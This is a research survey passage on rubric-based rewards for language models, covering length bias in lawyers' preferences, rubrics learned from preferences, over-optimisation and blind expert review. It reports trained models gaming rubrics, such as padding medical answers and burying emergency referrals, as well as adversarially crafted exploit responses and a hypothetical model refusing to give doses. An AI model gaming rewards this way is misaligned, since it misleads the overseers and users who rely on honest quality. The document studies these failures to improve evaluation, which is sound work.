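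Yang and colleagues also caution that the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real brief might be thorough but imprecise. The prompts may also have changed the writing style in ways that lawyers could notice without judging the legal substance. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience favoured the higher level only 55.7% of the time, so the intended order may not fully reflect what senior lawyers value.

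### The effect of length

In 99.3% of the human comparisons, the output meant to be better was also the longer one. The lawyers preferred the output meant to be better in 66.9% of comparisons. A rubric that rewarded only length would therefore have matched about 67% of their choices, roughly as often as an individual lawyer matched the majority of the others. Such a rubric would pass a preference test without containing any legal knowledge.

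To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues kept the excellent outputs and generated new good or intermediate ones that were longer. Twelve lawyers returned to make 300 comparisons with the new outputs. The excellent output had won 70.3% of the original comparisons but won only 43.7% of the new ones.

The researchers estimated the role of length with a simple model:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

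*L* is the part of the excellent outputs' advantage associated with length, and *Q* is the remainder. *L* is estimated at 13.3 points and *Q* at 7.0, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage. The 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 44% to 94%. The estimate also depends on two assumptions: that being longer helps the excellent output as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changed.

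The experiment shows that the lawyers' choices can't be treated as a pure measure of the intended quality. The figures don't prove that the lawyers were biased, because a longer memo may cover more exceptions or explain its reasoning better, and asking the model for a longer output may have improved the content. Developers who use expert choices to test a rubric should also test the rule "choose the longer output".

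### What rubrics learned from preferences can recover

Rubrics inferred from preferences contain only guesses at the annotators' reasons. Testing them on held-out choices still shows what share of them a short list of criteria can predict, and where the test can mislead.

An early example is *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024). A language model reads each pair and proposes principles that would explain the annotator's choice. The researchers group similar principles, test how often each predicts the annotators' choices, and keep the most useful ones. They call the resulting list a "lossy" and non-unique compression, meaning it leaves information out and other lists could explain the same choices.

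One experiment used 65 preference pairs to find the principles and another 65 to test them. GPT-4o predicted people's ordinary preferences about as well with the principles as without them. The model already shared most of those preferences, so the result didn't show whether the principles had captured anything.

Reversing every preference gave a much clearer result. In a larger version, with 324 pairs for finding principles and 324 for testing, the model matched 34% of the reversed choices without principles and 61% with principles learned from them. The improvement must have come from the principles, since they contradicted the model's default preferences. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed choices even with principles that GPT-4o had written, so a judge must also be able to follow a rubric that contradicts its default preferences.

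*PReMISE* used larger samples, with 1,000 pairs for finding criteria and a separate 3,000 for most of the testing. Its initial method favoured criteria that came up in many pairs. Length, for example, separates many pairs even though the longer response may win only half the time. The researchers then kept only criteria on which the preferred response usually scored higher, and average accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.6% across four collections of preferences, although one of them uses AI feedback.

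Five other methods reached 67.5% to 68.7%, despite producing very different rubrics. Auto-Rubric's criteria applied to an average of 3% of prompts and AgentEval's to 82%, yet their accuracies were 68.7% and 68.2%. AgentEval writes its criteria from a description of the task and uses no preferences. If it predicts choices as well as methods that learned from them, similar accuracy is weak evidence that a rubric has captured what these particular annotators wanted. With a smaller judge, the improved *PReMISE* rubrics did worse than no rubric.

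Harder pairs can separate rubrics more clearly. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, learned criteria from about 36,600 preference pairs and tested them on RubricBench, a benchmark whose pairs are hard to distinguish and often have misleading surface features. For each pair, their system calculates:

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,w_i\,z_i$$

Here *z* records which response is better on a criterion and by how much, *w* is the criterion's general importance, and *α* is its relevance to the prompt *x*. A positive *F* favours the first response. During training, the researchers look for pairs that the system gets wrong or barely gets right. A language model writes a plausible but worse response for each of these pairs, and the researchers use the comparisons to find missing criteria. When scoring new responses, the system picks six criteria after reading only the prompt, so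 it can't choose them to favour one response.

With the same judge model throughout, accuracy on RubricBench was:

| Guidance for the judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.2% |
| Rubric written by the judge | 59.0% |
| Rubric learned from preferences | 82.8% |
| Rubric written by people | 83.1% |

The learned criteria recovered almost all of the benefit of the human-written rubrics. They did less well on safety, scoring 83.8% compared with 92.5% for the human-written rubrics. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 80 safety pairs, so the gap may be seven pairs. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to rare, high-stakes distinctions, which a small set of critiques could easily omit.

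A high accuracy figure may also measure agreement with another model. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, an OpenAI method that trains a language model to write rubrics. ARGO rewards rubrics that lead a judge to make the same choices as a reward model, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences. On one set of user preferences, held-out accuracy was about 76% for rubrics trained on the reward model's labels and 64% for those trained on the users' original labels.

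Sodhi and colleagues define accuracy as agreement with the reward model, so the rubrics trained on its labels were scored against the same source they learned from. They suggest that the reward model gives the rubric a clearer target by smoothing out noise in people's choices, but the 12-point difference doesn't show that these rubrics predicted the users' choices any better.

ARGO also helps show what a reward model has learned. One rubric rewarded concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. Another, from a reward model for web pages, ranked visual appearance above working features, and that model gave the higher score to a page with broken buttons. A rubric that matched these preferences perfectly would still be a poor guide to what OpenAI wanted.

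### Agreement for the wrong reasons

A rubric can match expert choices because it rewards length, because the judge's preferences already match the experts', or because the test pairs are too easy. To help separate these explanations, developers write or select matched pairs, in which the outputs differ in one feature or a suspected shortcut conflicts with the reason the expert gave.

For the feverish baby, matched pairs can separate a rubric that rewards putting the urgent advice first from one that rewards answers under 80 words:

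| Pair of answers | Doctor's expected choice | Order rubric | Length rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short with urgent advice first, or long with causes first | Urgent advice first | Urgent advice first | Urgent advice first |
| Long with urgent advice first, or short with causes first | Urgent advice first | Urgent advice first | Causes first |
| Short or long, both with urgent advice first | No clear preference | Tie | Short |

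In the first pair, both rubrics agree with the doctor. In the second, the length rubric disagrees with the doctor, and the third tests whether the doctor cares about length. Developers still need the doctor's actual choices, because the experiment with the lawyers shows how much a change in length can affect experts' preferences.

Other pairs can test the judge instead of the rubric. Developers can remove an item from the rubric and check whether the judge still favours the answer that meets it. If so, the item isn't responsible for the judge's agreement with the experts. To test whether a rubric rewards superficial polish, developers can pair a plainly written correct answer with an elegant one that contains the error an expert criticised.

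Gunjal and colleagues used a related method in their preference test. They had OpenAI's o3 worsen 3,027 medical answers vetted by clinicians, for example by removing a safety warning or adding a subtle medical error. People then checked that the altered answers were worse. Judge models of every size identified the vetted answer more often with a rubric, and the smallest models improved most. Rubrics written with reference answers worked better than those written without.

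Each pair consists of an answer that a clinician approved and a version that o3 made worse. The test therefore covers only the faults o3 introduced, and it doesn't show which of two naturally written answers a clinician would choose. The comparison may also favour the rubrics written with reference answers. If the reference was the approved answer itself, the rubric listed facts from one of the two answers being compared, so removing one of those facts would lower the altered answer's score. An expert critique of a different answer would be a fairer source for the rubric.

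Attempts to exploit a rubric can reveal weaknesses that tests on ordinary preference pairs miss. In *PReMISE*, one language model wrote responses designed to score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose, and another checked whether the high-scoring responses did violate it. These attacks succeeded about 30% of the time against the Auto-Rubric criteria and 52% against those from the method of Findeis and colleagues, although the two sets had similar accuracy on held-out preferences. The exact rates are uncertain because a majority of human reviewers confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits that the checking model reported.

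Matched pairs can reveal a problem with the doctor's choices as well as with the rubric. If the doctor complains about order but picks the shorter answer whichever advice comes first, a rubric that rewards brevity will match the doctor's choices but contradict the critique. The developers should then show the doctor both pairs and ask which answer a parent should receive.

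## Blind expert review of outputs trained on the rubric

A rubric can match the doctor's preferences on almost every existing answer about the feverish baby and still train a model whose answers the doctor dislikes. Preference tests use outputs that models already write, but training pushes the model toward outputs that the rubric scores highly, which can include kinds too rare to appear in the test.

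Suppose one answer in 1,000 lists every possible cause, warning sign and home remedy, and the rubric gives it full marks even though it buries the advice to seek same-day care. A test on 200 pairs contains 400 answers, so it has a 67% chance of including no answer like this. Training that generates 80,000 answers would produce about 80. Each would tend to score higher than the others in its group, so training would make such answers more common.

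*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a real case much like this one. A model trained on medical rubrics answered the prompt "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters. The answer failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which says the referral must not be buried in a long text. In another case, the trained model didn't advise calling 911 until 2,165 characters into its answer.

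### Rewards that rise while quality falls

Researchers call this over-optimisation. The reward keeps rising, but quality by some other measure stalls or falls.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one AI judge graded the small model Qwen3-4B on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Training raised the model's score on criteria specific to each conversation from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Training also made the model's answers four times as long, but length alone doesn't explain the fall, because cutting the answers by 42% barely changed the consensus score.

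Quality may improve before it falls. In the medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training-type score and a separate reference score rose together until about step 240. The reference score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, averaging 28.2% over the last 200 of 600 steps, while the training-type score climbed to 72%. In science, the reference score fell 22 points from its peak. A developer who reviews only the final model could miss a better version from earlier in training.

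Some of the extra reward comes from the judge's mistakes. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share, by weight, of the rubric items the training judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three of a set of stronger models. With a weak judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training, while with a strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. *MetaRubric* (2026) found that judges gave credit throughout training for requirements an answer had omitted entirely.

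Even with the strong judge, AI judges that could see the rubric disagreed with those that couldn't. On medical questions, a panel using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while the same panel without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Conciseness fell the most, by 2.91 points on a seven-point scale. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, so adding material was an easy way to gain points. Experts often complain in their critiques about material that shouldn't be there, and a rubric that kept those complaints might be harder to exploit.

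These declines are all in scores from AI judges, so they are only indirect evidence of what experts would think. AI judges can also contradict each other, and developers need experts to settle such disagreements. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two AI judges compared science answers without a rubric, and one chose the untrained model's answer in 1.2% of pairs while the other chose it in 90.3%.

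### Designing the review

In a blind review, experts compare outputs without knowing which model or reward produced them. Developers should remove the models' names and shuffle the outputs in every comparison. A model may still have a recognisable style, so it helps to ask reviewers afterwards to guess which outputs came from the trained model, since accurate guesses would mean the review was not really blind.

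Both models should have the same target length, because experts may prefer longer outputs for reasons unrelated to the critiques. However, if the experts complained that answers were too long, matching the lengths would hide the change they wanted. A second set of comparisons at each model's natural length would show whether training corrected the problem.

The experts who wrote the critiques can best judge whether the model still makes the mistakes they described. But if they also wrote or approved the rubric, they may look for its items and overlook new problems. As in preference tests, developers should also include other experts and report their choices separately. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), which trained a model to support decisions about hospital patients, clinicians chose between outputs before they worked on the grading criteria, so the criteria could not influence their choices.

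Reviewers should explain each choice in their own words, because an overall preference can hide a repeated mistake. Suppose doctors complain about the order of the advice in 12 of 20 answers from the untrained model and 13 of 20 from the trained one. Training has not fixed the order, even if the doctors prefer most of the trained model's answers for their clarity.

The choice of comparison models matters most. Each of these models would start from the same untrained model and receive the same training prompts and number of steps:

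| Model to compare with the rubric-trained one | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| The untrained model | Whether training improved the outputs at all |
| A model trained on a rubric written without the critiques | Whether the critiques contributed anything |
| A model trained on ratings from a judge that reads the full critiques | Whether condensing them into a rubric lost something useful |
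| A model trained on the same experts' scores or choices | Whether their explanations helped beyond their verdicts |

*CLR-voyance* compared its model with GPT-5, another medical model and its own untrained version. The comparison with GPT-5 shows how useful the new model is, but the two models differ in so many ways that we can learn little about the reward from the result.

### Experts' opinions of research plans

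Goel and colleagues carried out one of the larger expert reviews of a model trained on rubrics. Their 25 experts ranged from graduate students to senior practitioners. For each of 100 research goals, three experts graded the rubric items and compared the trained model's plan with the untrained model's. At 45 minutes per comparison, the work took 225 hours. The paper's main text does not say whether the experts knew which model had written which plan.

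The experts scored each plan from 1 to 10 for how useful it would be to an average graduate student, then compared the plans on five narrower questions:

| Question | Preferred the trained model |
|---|---|
| Addresses the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Would lead to better outcomes | 73.4% |
| Proposes a sounder investigation | 72.5% |
| Overall score | 70.0% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with fewer unnecessary steps | 36.4% |

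The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89, where 8 means a clear plan with only minor mistakes. All three experts preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the untrained model's for 2. If each expert independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan, the expected numbers would be about 34 and 3. The experts therefore generally preferred the trained model but showed little agreement beyond that about which plans had improved, although tied scores may hide some agreement.

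The experts' judgments of feasibility got worse as the reward rose. The reward covered feasibility, since efficiency was one of the training judge's seven guidelines. That judge, a copy of the untrained model, scored efficiency as improving during training. Claude 4 Sonnet, which played no part in the reward, scored it as declining, which is consistent with the experts' answers. Even when an expert's complaint is distilled into a rubric, the reward can therefore fail to reflect it because the judge can't recognise the fault.

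Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100 for the expert review, and the overall result might have been worse if training had continued. After about step 120, the training judge's scores kept rising but Claude's began to diverge from them, and later plans contained more unnecessary detail. They had also penalised plans longer than 750 words, because plans grew much longer in early experiments.

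Because these rubrics came from published papers, the study does not test whether distilling critiques into rubrics preserves their intent. But the experts rated 84% of the items as necessary for a good plan, so training can make outputs worse in a way that experts notice even when they approve of most of the rubric.

### Rubrics learned from expert writing

AI judges using ordinary rubrics can score AI writing above expert writing even before any training on those rubrics. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed a section from high-quality academic papers and had AI models write a replacement of similar length. Without a target length, the models tended to write two or three times as much as the original. AI judges without a rubric chose the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the models. With rubrics written by GPT-5.6, they scored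 the AI version higher every time.

The rubrics were at fault because they listed claims, methods and results from across the paper. A section that summarised everything therefore scored well, while human-written sections lost points for leaving out details that belonged elsewhere.

Li and colleagues corrected this with RL-XAR (reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics). They start by giving a language model a prompt on how to write a rubric for a missing section. A second model is given the scores these rubrics assign to the expert and AI versions, along with the cases where the AI version scores higher. It then revises the prompt to widen the gap in the expert version's favour. It is instructed to use real differences in quality, not superficial signs of AI writing.

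The researchers revised the prompt using eight papers and tested it on five others. On those five, AI sections initially averaged 7.6 and the expert originals 3.4. After five rounds of revision, the originals scored 2.76 points higher than the AI sections. The new rubrics rewarded a section for keeping to its purpose and selecting its details carefully.

The researchers then trained the model Qwen3.5-27B on 2,244 missing sections. After the first round of training, they wrote a second rubric to find the faults that still separated the model from the experts, and trained on both. They kept a third rubric for evaluation. In this table, the expert originals score 10 on every rubric:

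| Model | Rubric 1 | Rubric 2 | Rubric 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Trained on rubric 1 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Trained on rubrics 1 and 2 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

The first round of training clearly shows over-optimisation. The model overtook the experts on the rubric it was trained on, but its score on the second rubric fell from 10.4 to 7.0. Since the untrained model did well on the second rubric, training must have introduced most of the faults that lowered the score. The second round of training only brought that score back to where it started.

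The paper's authors then judged sections for their own papers, without knowing which version came from the trained model. They preferred the trained model's version 16 times and the untrained model's twice. They said the untrained model often wrote a miniature version of the whole paper and included unnecessary numbers. The revised rubrics penalise these faults, so the authors' reasons match the reward as well as their choices. But they had developed the method, so even with blinding they knew which faults it was meant to remove.

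For stories, where the model had to continue a published work of fiction, the authors preferred the trained model 19 to 1. Its score on the learned rubric rose from 2.8 to 8.2. Training also lengthened its average sentence from 13.4 words to 27.1, compared with 17.1 for the human writers. When the researchers added a reward, computed directly from the text, for resembling human writing in features such as sentence length, the average fell to 19.7 words. The rubric score stayed at 8.2, so the rubric apparently doesn't measure a change that many readers would notice.

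Scores for Wikipedia articles improved much less, from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues attribute the small gain partly to the training judge, which was too weak to recognise good articles reliably. These scores come from an AI judge, not from readers.

RL-XAR learns from finished expert writing, which shows what experts produce but not why. A rubric distilled from critiques could use the experts' reasons directly, but it would have fewer examples of good output. It might therefore be better at removing known faults and worse at setting a standard for the whole text.

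### What 16 wins out of 18 can show

A sign test asks how often a result at least this lopsided would occur if readers were equally likely to choose either model. For 16 wins in 18 comparisons, it counts the ways to get 16, 17 or 18 wins, divides by the number of possible outcomes, and doubles the result because the untrained model could equally have won:

$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{18}{16}+\binom{18}{17}+\binom{18}{18}}{2^{18}} = 2 \times \frac{153+18+1}{262{,}144} \approx 0.0013$$

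Chance alone would produce a result this extreme about once in 760 such reviews. The 95% confidence interval for the trained model's win rate runs from about 65% to 99%, so the improvement could be modest or very large. For the stories, *p* is about 0.00004.

The test assumes the comparisons are independent. If the 18 sections came from six papers, and all the sections from one paper won or lost together, there would be only six independent results. Even six wins out of six would give a *p* of 0.03.

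A small *p* also doesn't show why the readers chose as they did. Training on the three-item rubric for the feverish baby could make the model much more likely to call for same-day care, while the model still lists the causes first every time. The doctor might well prefer 16 of 18 new answers even though the complaint about order had no effect on the model. The sign test uses only the number of answers preferred, so it would give the same result whether or not the complaint had an effect.

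Almost any sensible reward may be enough to beat an untrained model. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, trained models on expert-level science and mathematics questions with several different rewards. Human-written rubrics raised the model's win rate, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 31.9% to 51.8%. A language model's overall rating, with no rubric, raised it to 44.0%, and rubrics written by a language model raised it to 46.4%. Both of these rewards therefore achieved more than half of the improvement without human-written rubrics.

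The study of research plans supports the same conclusion. Goel and colleagues trained separate models on medical papers, machine-learning papers and preprints in several quantitative subjects. According to AI graders, the medical model wrote better plans for the preprints' goals than the model trained on preprints did. The medical model must have learned largely general qualities, such as being thorough and specific, which experts in almost any field would probably prefer.

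*ResidencyRL* (2026), which trains models in simulated encounters with patients, reports a larger review. Clinicians compared a trained model with its baseline, Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 97 cases without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model overall in 87.6% of cases. On the safety of the treatment plan, they preferred it in 42.3%, preferred the baseline in 3.1% and saw no difference in the rest. This is strong evidence that training helped and that expert approval can rise along with a rubric score. Like the smaller reviews, though, it doesn't show which of the reward's criteria were responsible.

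Comparing two trained models is more informative about the critiques, but the difference between the models is likely to be smaller. If experts prefer the model trained on the critiques' rubric 60% of the time, developers need about 200 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% threshold. At the pace of the research-plan study, that would take 150 hours.

### Checks without experts

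Many studies skip blind expert review because AI judges are much cheaper. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a model on expert-curated rubrics for following instructions, and its average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. However, the same judge provided both the training reward and these scores, and the researchers had chosen the best version of the model using the same 81 prompts on which it was scored. With a different judge and newly generated answers, the gain was 0.023, which is small enough to be due to chance.

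Bansal and colleagues went further to guard against a model that merely scores well with its training judge. They had two language models from other families, which never saw the rubric, rate the search system's final answers. Adding the expert rubric to the reward raised the answers' average rating from 0.743 to about 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the rewrites evidently led to slightly better answers. But the judges compared those answers with a known correct answer and did not assess the rewrites, which were what the experts had criticised. The experts could have graded another 100 rewrites from the trained model as they had graded the first 100.

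An independent AI judge also has biases. *CLR-voyance* compared five AI judges' choices with clinicians' choices in cases where two clinicians had agreed. No judge agreed most with both groups of clinicians, and GPT-5 agreed least with both. It preferred its own output to the new model's in every comparison. Developers can use AI judges to decide which versions of a model experts should review, as Goel and colleagues did with Claude, but they should check the judges against experts on the trained models' outputs.

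### Adding criteria during training

If training produces faults that nobody anticipated, the rubric could change as they appear. Rezaei and colleagues' OnlineRubrics method does this. At each step, the model in training answers the same prompt as a control model, which is either the original version or the version from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares a pair of answers, identifies differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into new weighted criteria. Eight such comparisons add about eight criteria to that prompt's rubric after duplicates are removed.

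The researchers give a mathematical argument for the method. Suppose the experts' full standard is a weighted sum of criteria and the judge applies every criterion correctly. The training update that the rubric produces, *g_rubric*, then differs from the update the full standard would produce, *g_full*, by a limited amount:

$$\lVert g_{\text{full}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \le S \sum_{i \in \text{missing}} |w_i|$$

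The sum is the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric, and *S* measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion lowers the limit. But by the same reasoning, adding a criterion that isn't part of the experts' standard adds its weight to the sum, so it can do as much harm as an omission.

The starting rubrics were written by people, with an average of 18 items for each expert-level question and about 10 for each general one. The researchers trained separate models on the two sets. These results are for the version that uses the previous step as the control:

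| Measure | Untrained | Fixed human-written rubrics | OnlineRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions, rubric score | 33.6 | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| Expert questions, win rate | 31.9% | 51.8% | 56.5% |
| GPQA, difficult science questions | 34.7% | 36.2% | 38.1% |
| AlpacaEval, general requests | 30.0% | 46.4% | 55.0% |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.2% | 28.0% | 30.4% |

With the original model as the control, the win rate on expert questions was even higher, at 61.0%. GPQA has known correct answers, so the improvement there doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers, most of the apparent gain disappears after adjusting for length. Fixed rubrics raised the ordinary win rate by 16.4 points but lowered the adjusted rate by 0.2. OnlineRubrics added 8.6 points to the ordinary rate but only 2.4 to the adjusted one.

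Some of the new criteria, such as one against excessive detail and long lists, address faults that over-optimisation produces. Others reward practicality or careful handling of uncertainty. An expert might agree with them all, but o3-mini chose them, and no expert reviewed the trained outputs. In the feverish baby example, the same procedure could add the missing criterion about order, or it could add one that rewards a fuller list of causes.

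Developers could keep the comparison step but have the doctor interpret it. When training produces a new kind of answer, they could show it to the doctor beside an earlier one and ask for a critique. The doctor couldn't do this for every prompt at every step, but could review a sample at intervals and approve or reject the types of criteria o3-mini proposes most often.

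## What is lost when a critique is split into items

Even a developer who reads every critique carefully will lose some of what the experts wrote, because the usual rules for writing rubric items exclude it. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, want a judge to be able to assess each item on its own, without outside context or specialist knowledge. But a doctor who writes "this warning comes too late" is comparing the warning with the rest of the answer and using medical knowledge to decide what counts as late.

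### Place and conditions

Suppose an answer about a burn doesn't tell the reader to cool the skin until the last line, and a doctor highlights that line and writes "this is buried". The comment will probably become the rubric item "tells the reader to cool the burn". A model trained on that item could earn full marks with the advice still in the last line.

*Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026) contains data that could be used to measure this loss. Students on a computer science course wrote short research proposals. Instructors and other students attached comments to passages, labelled each comment as a strength, a weakness or something else, and then wrote a general review. Instructors also scored each draft on 36 fixed criteria. Drafts received 41 comments on average. Unlike these comments, a low score for methodology doesn't show which sentence caused it. Because the same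 drafts have both kinds of feedback, researchers could count how many comments the criteria cover and how many stop making sense without the passage.

Experts may also agree most about where a text's problems are. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked professional copy-editors to highlight passages that made a text read like slop, a popular term for low-quality writing that seems to come from AI. For each pair of editors, 64% to 80% of the highlighted passages in news articles overlapped. When the editors judged whether a whole text was slop, their agreement was close to chance, with a kappa between −0.12 and 0.11. Reducing their critiques to an item such as "doesn't read like AI slop" would discard the locations they mostly agreed on and keep only the overall judgment.

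The real contrast is probably smaller than the gap between these figures. The overlap figure isn't corrected for chance, and editors who highlight a lot of text will overlap by luck. Kappa also tends to be low when one answer is much more common, and the editors called only 36% of articles slop. On a measure less sensitive to this imbalance, their agreement was still poor, at 0.07 to 0.21.

Splitting a critique into items can also drop its conditions. A lawyer might write, "With a client this small, leave out the arbitration clause." If the item becomes "has no arbitration clause", a model trained on it will leave the clause out of every contract, including those that need it. In the anaphylaxis case that Tkachenko and colleagues described, an item that made no exception for emergencies reversed the ranking of two answers. A language model wrote that item, so the case shows the effect a missing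 condition can have, but not how often rubrics drop conditions that experts stated.

### Reasons, repairs and doubts

An item can lose the reason for a criticism, as happened with one Exposía proposal on AI in cancer research. An instructor commented that the goals were broad and the main research question wasn't clearly stated. A reviewer explained that an explicit question gives structure to the whole proposal. The matching criterion is only that the proposal states a clear research question. A model trained on it could add a sentence beginning "Our research question is" without improving the plan's structure.

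In this case, the instructors' written comments agreed more than their scores did. Both noticed the missing question, but one gave the draft 1 point out of 2 and the other gave it 0. The AI judges differed even more. GPT-5.2 gave it 0, Claude Opus gave it 1 and Llama 3.3 gave it 2.

A judge can ignore a reason even when the item includes it. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 verdicts in which the training judge gave credit that all three stronger models refused. In 16.6% of them, the answer made the main claim but left out a rationale, contrast or qualification that the item required. A language model sorted these errors into types, so the percentage is approximate.

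Suggested repairs are also easy to lose. A doctor's critique that says "Move the dose to the top and cut the history of the drug" might become the item "makes the dose easy to find". A model could satisfy that item by repeating the dose three times in bold, which would make the answer longer when the doctor wanted it shorter. The loss isn't always harmful, because an expert may accept several other repairs, and an item that required the suggested one would be too narrow.

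Exposía could help measure this loss because it contains both the students' drafts and their revised proposals. If a student followed a piece of advice, a rubric that preserved the advice should score the revision higher than the draft. But revisions averaged 649 words and drafts 528, so researchers would need to check that the rubric wasn't just rewarding length.

Experts often indicate how sure they are, but a met-or-unmet item can't record this. "I'd want to check, but this dose looks high for a two-year-old" may become "doesn't recommend too high a dose", worth as many points as a criticism the doctor was certain about. A model could respond by refusing to give doses at all. Developers might try to express doubt by lowering the item's weight, but the weight already represents importance, so 3 points could mean either a grave danger the doctor was unsure about or a trivial fault the doctor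 was certain about. The claim that this loss matters is based on argument rather than measurement, but it would take little effort to have a second doctor check the uncertain criticism before it becomes an item.

### Approval of a deliberate omission

The first doctor in the feverish-baby example thought the list of causes could be cut. This permission is awkward to express as an item, because "lists likely causes" contradicts it and "doesn't list likely causes" turns it into a ban. The rubric matches the doctor's view only if it has no item about causes, but later readers won't be able to tell whether the omission is deliberate. An automatic search for missing criteria could then add one.

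Experts may rarely praise a writer for sensibly leaving something out because of how they give feedback. In Exposía, 59% of comments marked weaknesses and 18% marked strengths. Reviewers also had to highlight text to make a comment, which made it hard to comment on an omission.

Rubrics are even more lopsided. The machine-generated rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used mostly rewarded responses for containing something, and even in HealthBench, only 22.5% of the weight went to items that checked whether something was true or absent. During training on the machine-generated rubrics, the share of "contains this" items that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and absence items it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The researchers didn't retrain the model on rebalanced rubrics, so they can't say how much of its wordiness the imbalance caused.

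*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests that the loss is real but its size is hard to estimate. A second AI judge also found that the trained model did worse on the physicians' criteria, but by only 8.2 points, compared with 28.1 for the first judge. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect before any training, when rubrics penalised human authors for details they had left out on purpose.

Developers can protect these judgments by keeping a list of approved omissions beside the rubric and checking every proposed item against it.

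### Qualities that experts recognise but can't list

A reader of an AI-written condolence letter might say, "There's nothing wrong with it, but nobody would believe a friend wrote this." The reader noticed a real problem but didn't name a feature that would fix it. In a rubric, the comment would probably become "uses a warm, personal tone", and a model trained on that item might open every letter by saying how deeply sorry it is.

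Sadler (2009) claims in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* that markers who use fixed criteria would give many complex student works the wrong grade even if they applied the criteria without error. He argues that every list of criteria leaves some out. Published lists for essays usually have 6 to 12 criteria, while a collection he assembled from such lists had more than 50 and was still incomplete. Some essays will therefore owe their quality to something the list omits. A marker may be able to name the missing criterion only after reading the essay, and cannot use it then because the students were promised that only the published criteria would count.

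Other qualities may be impossible to put into words. Sadler draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, which people acquire through shared experience rather than from written rules. Sadler thinks adding more criteria doesn't solve the problem, because the further a marker divides a judgment, the harder it is to restore what held the parts together. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI judges of creative work, where a piece can be valuable in ways that nobody anticipated when writing the rubric.

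Sadler also proposes a strict test. A list of criteria is sufficient only if nobody can find or create either of the following:

- an outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion
- a work that is strong on every criterion but isn't good

Developers could ask experts to look for both. Training on the rubric already supplies candidates for the second kind.

Sadler's evidence is informal. He describes patterns he discussed with other academics but doesn't count how often they occur. He also admits that there is no independent measure of quality to show that an overall judgment is more accurate than a sum of criteria. Fatigue, favouritism and the previous essay the marker read can also skew overall judgments.

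Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011), in *Mark my words*, recorded 12 lecturers thinking aloud as each graded two student assignments. Almost all arrived at an overall judgment, and the researchers saw no sign that anyone marked separate elements and then combined them. Six consulted written criteria, mostly to refine or justify a grade they already had in mind. Those who used the criteria while reading tended to check whether the student had included something rather than how well the student had done it.

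The sample was small, the lecturers had volunteered, and talking aloud may have changed how they worked. Of the six lecturers who consulted criteria, five trained schoolteachers, so whether people consult them may depend on their profession. A doctor used to clinical checklists might judge more systematically than a literature lecturer.

If experts judge first and explain afterwards, some of the loss happens before anyone writes a rubric. A sincere critique may leave out what led the expert to the judgment, so a rubric could include every point in the critique and still predict the expert's next choice poorly.

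### How much preference written criteria miss

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this gap in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They gathered 2.8 million texts from seven fields, with records of which ones editors, reviewers, prize juries or readers had favoured. For each of 42 tasks, they used language models to search for criteria that would predict these choices. They then trained one model to predict the choices from the texts' scores on those criteria, and another that could also read the texts. Any improvement in the second model's predictions over the first's reflects preferences that a model can learn from examples but that the criteria don't capture.

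They score each model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a favoured text above one that wasn't favoured. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of predictable preference that the criteria capture is:

$$\text{articulated share} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full text}} - 0.5}$$

For upvotes on short stories posted to Reddit, the criteria reached 0.665 and the full text 0.792, a share of about 57%. Increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised their score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimate that adding more would not raise it above 0.668. Better wording and stronger judges didn't close the gap either.

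Part of the gap may not reflect quality, because a model that reads the full text can also learn irrelevant cues. The researchers estimate that removing all such cues would lower the model's score to about 0.73, which would raise the criteria's share to roughly 73%.

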